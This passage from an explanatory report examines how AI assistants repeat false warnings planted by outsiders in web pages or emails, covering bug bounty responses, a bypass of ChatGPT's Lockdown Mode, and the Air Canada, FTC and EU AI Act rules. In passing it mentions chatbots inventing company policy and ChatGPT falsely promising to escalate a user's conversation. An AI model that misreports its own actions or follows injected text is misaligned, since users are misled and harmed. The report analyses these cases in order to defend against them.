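Microsoft's reasons justify lowering the severity of the Copilot Chat leak by one level, but not closing the report without a fix. A fix was feasible, since Google already blocked external images in Gemini.

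The Gemini warning ranks last only because it is hardest to fix. A victim who reads a password to a caller may lose as much as one who types it into a phishing page. Removing invisible text would stop the version Figueroa described, but not a warning in the visible part of a long email.

Companies have been more willing to act on data leaks. In June 2026, OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research to prevent data theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). When researchers bypassed it and reached a user's chat history, OpenAI patched the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. An optional mode makes users choose between protection and useful features. Users would lose much less if the company blocked images from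 summarised pages, so it can reasonably make that choice for everyone.

### Writing a report that a company can act on

OpenAI (2026) started a separate bounty programme for safety problems on March 25, after rejecting Radware's report and before receiving Permiso's. The programme accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities. A prompt injection report qualifies only if an outsider's text makes an agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least half the time.

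A researcher can show this with a modest number of attempts. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed nine or more times in ten independent attempts only about 1% of the time, so nine successes are good evidence that an attack meets the threshold. Six successes are not good evidence, because an attack with a true rate of 40% would do at least that well about one time in six.

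The threshold helps staff who have to reproduce the attack, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that seldom works can still reach many people if the attacker sends it widely.

A false account warning in a chat reply may not count as an agent's harmful action. But OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical fix. A researcher reporting a false notice should therefore name the fix, such as not loading images from a summarised page. Reporting the image, the link and the wording separately also helps. Otherwise, the company may reject the whole report because it cannot fix the wording.

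### Air Canada and its chatbot

A bounty decision does not settle whether a company owes compensation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, held the airline liable for a false statement by its chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which excluded requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

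Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found negligent misrepresentation, which required five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The statement was untrue or misleading.
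- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The link to the correct policy did not help the airline. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

This reasoning fits an invented policy like Cursor's, because the company's own program misinformed customers about the company's service. It is harder to apply to a planted warning, because the user would have to show that the platform had failed to take reasonable care, and the platform would blame the criminal who wrote the text. A platform that had received a detailed report of the same attack and changed nothing would probably find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

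The ruling is also a limited precedent, because other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada presented a weak defence. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not settle whether well-drafted terms could protect a company. A claim of this kind also needs a loss that a tribunal can measure. That may be hard to show for someone like Allan Brooks, who lost time and a chance to get help when ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate his conversation.

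### The US impersonation rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, targets impostors through its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which took effect on April 1, 2024. According to the FTC's summary, nobody may "materially and falsely pose as" a business, directly or by implication, or misrepresent a connection with one.

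Someone who plants a fake OpenAI account notice in a web page probably breaks the FTC's rule against impersonating businesses, as does someone who publishes a shared chat that poses as Apple Support. The FTC has to find these people before it can act against them, and many work abroad or under false names. The rule doesn't apply well to the platform that displays the notice, because the platform is not posing as another business.

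In March 2024, the FTC proposed extending liability to suppliers of goods or services used in impersonation. Suppliers would have been liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product this way. Legal Dive noted that such a provision could affect companies that provide AI tools.

According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, technology groups objected to the provision, arguing that companies would have to police the misuse of their products and that the cost could discourage useful technology. The think tank TechFreedom also questioned whether the provision could apply to AI tools covered by Section 230, the law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

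The Abundance Institute, which also objected, argued that the FTC had no example of a supplier that had itself passed on a false statement. That objection would be weaker for an AI assistant, because an assistant that repeats a planted account warning does pass one on.

In December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time", so it never ruled on these objections. The FTC had also argued that existing law prohibited supplying the means for deception. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's account of what the provision would change and cost. The FTC could still try to bring a case under the general law, but without a specific rule on suppliers.

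Even the dropped provision might not have covered the running example, because it targeted companies that had reason to know about an impersonation scheme, and a platform usually has no warning about a particular web page. A company that ignored repeated reports of the same weakness would be in a worse position, though how much worse is uncertain.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. These companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest.

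The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks, so those providers need to check the deadline. The proposed extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

That duty would have been relevant to Cursor's support program, which answered customers as "Sam". It does little for a ChatGPT user who already knows they are talking to an AI. A machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, is no more useful, since it would not distinguish the false warning from the rest of the reply.

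Article 50 does not require a platform to separate its own notices from the model's text or to name the outside page that influenced a reply. A company could comply with it fully and still display the false account warning with no sign that a stranger caused it.
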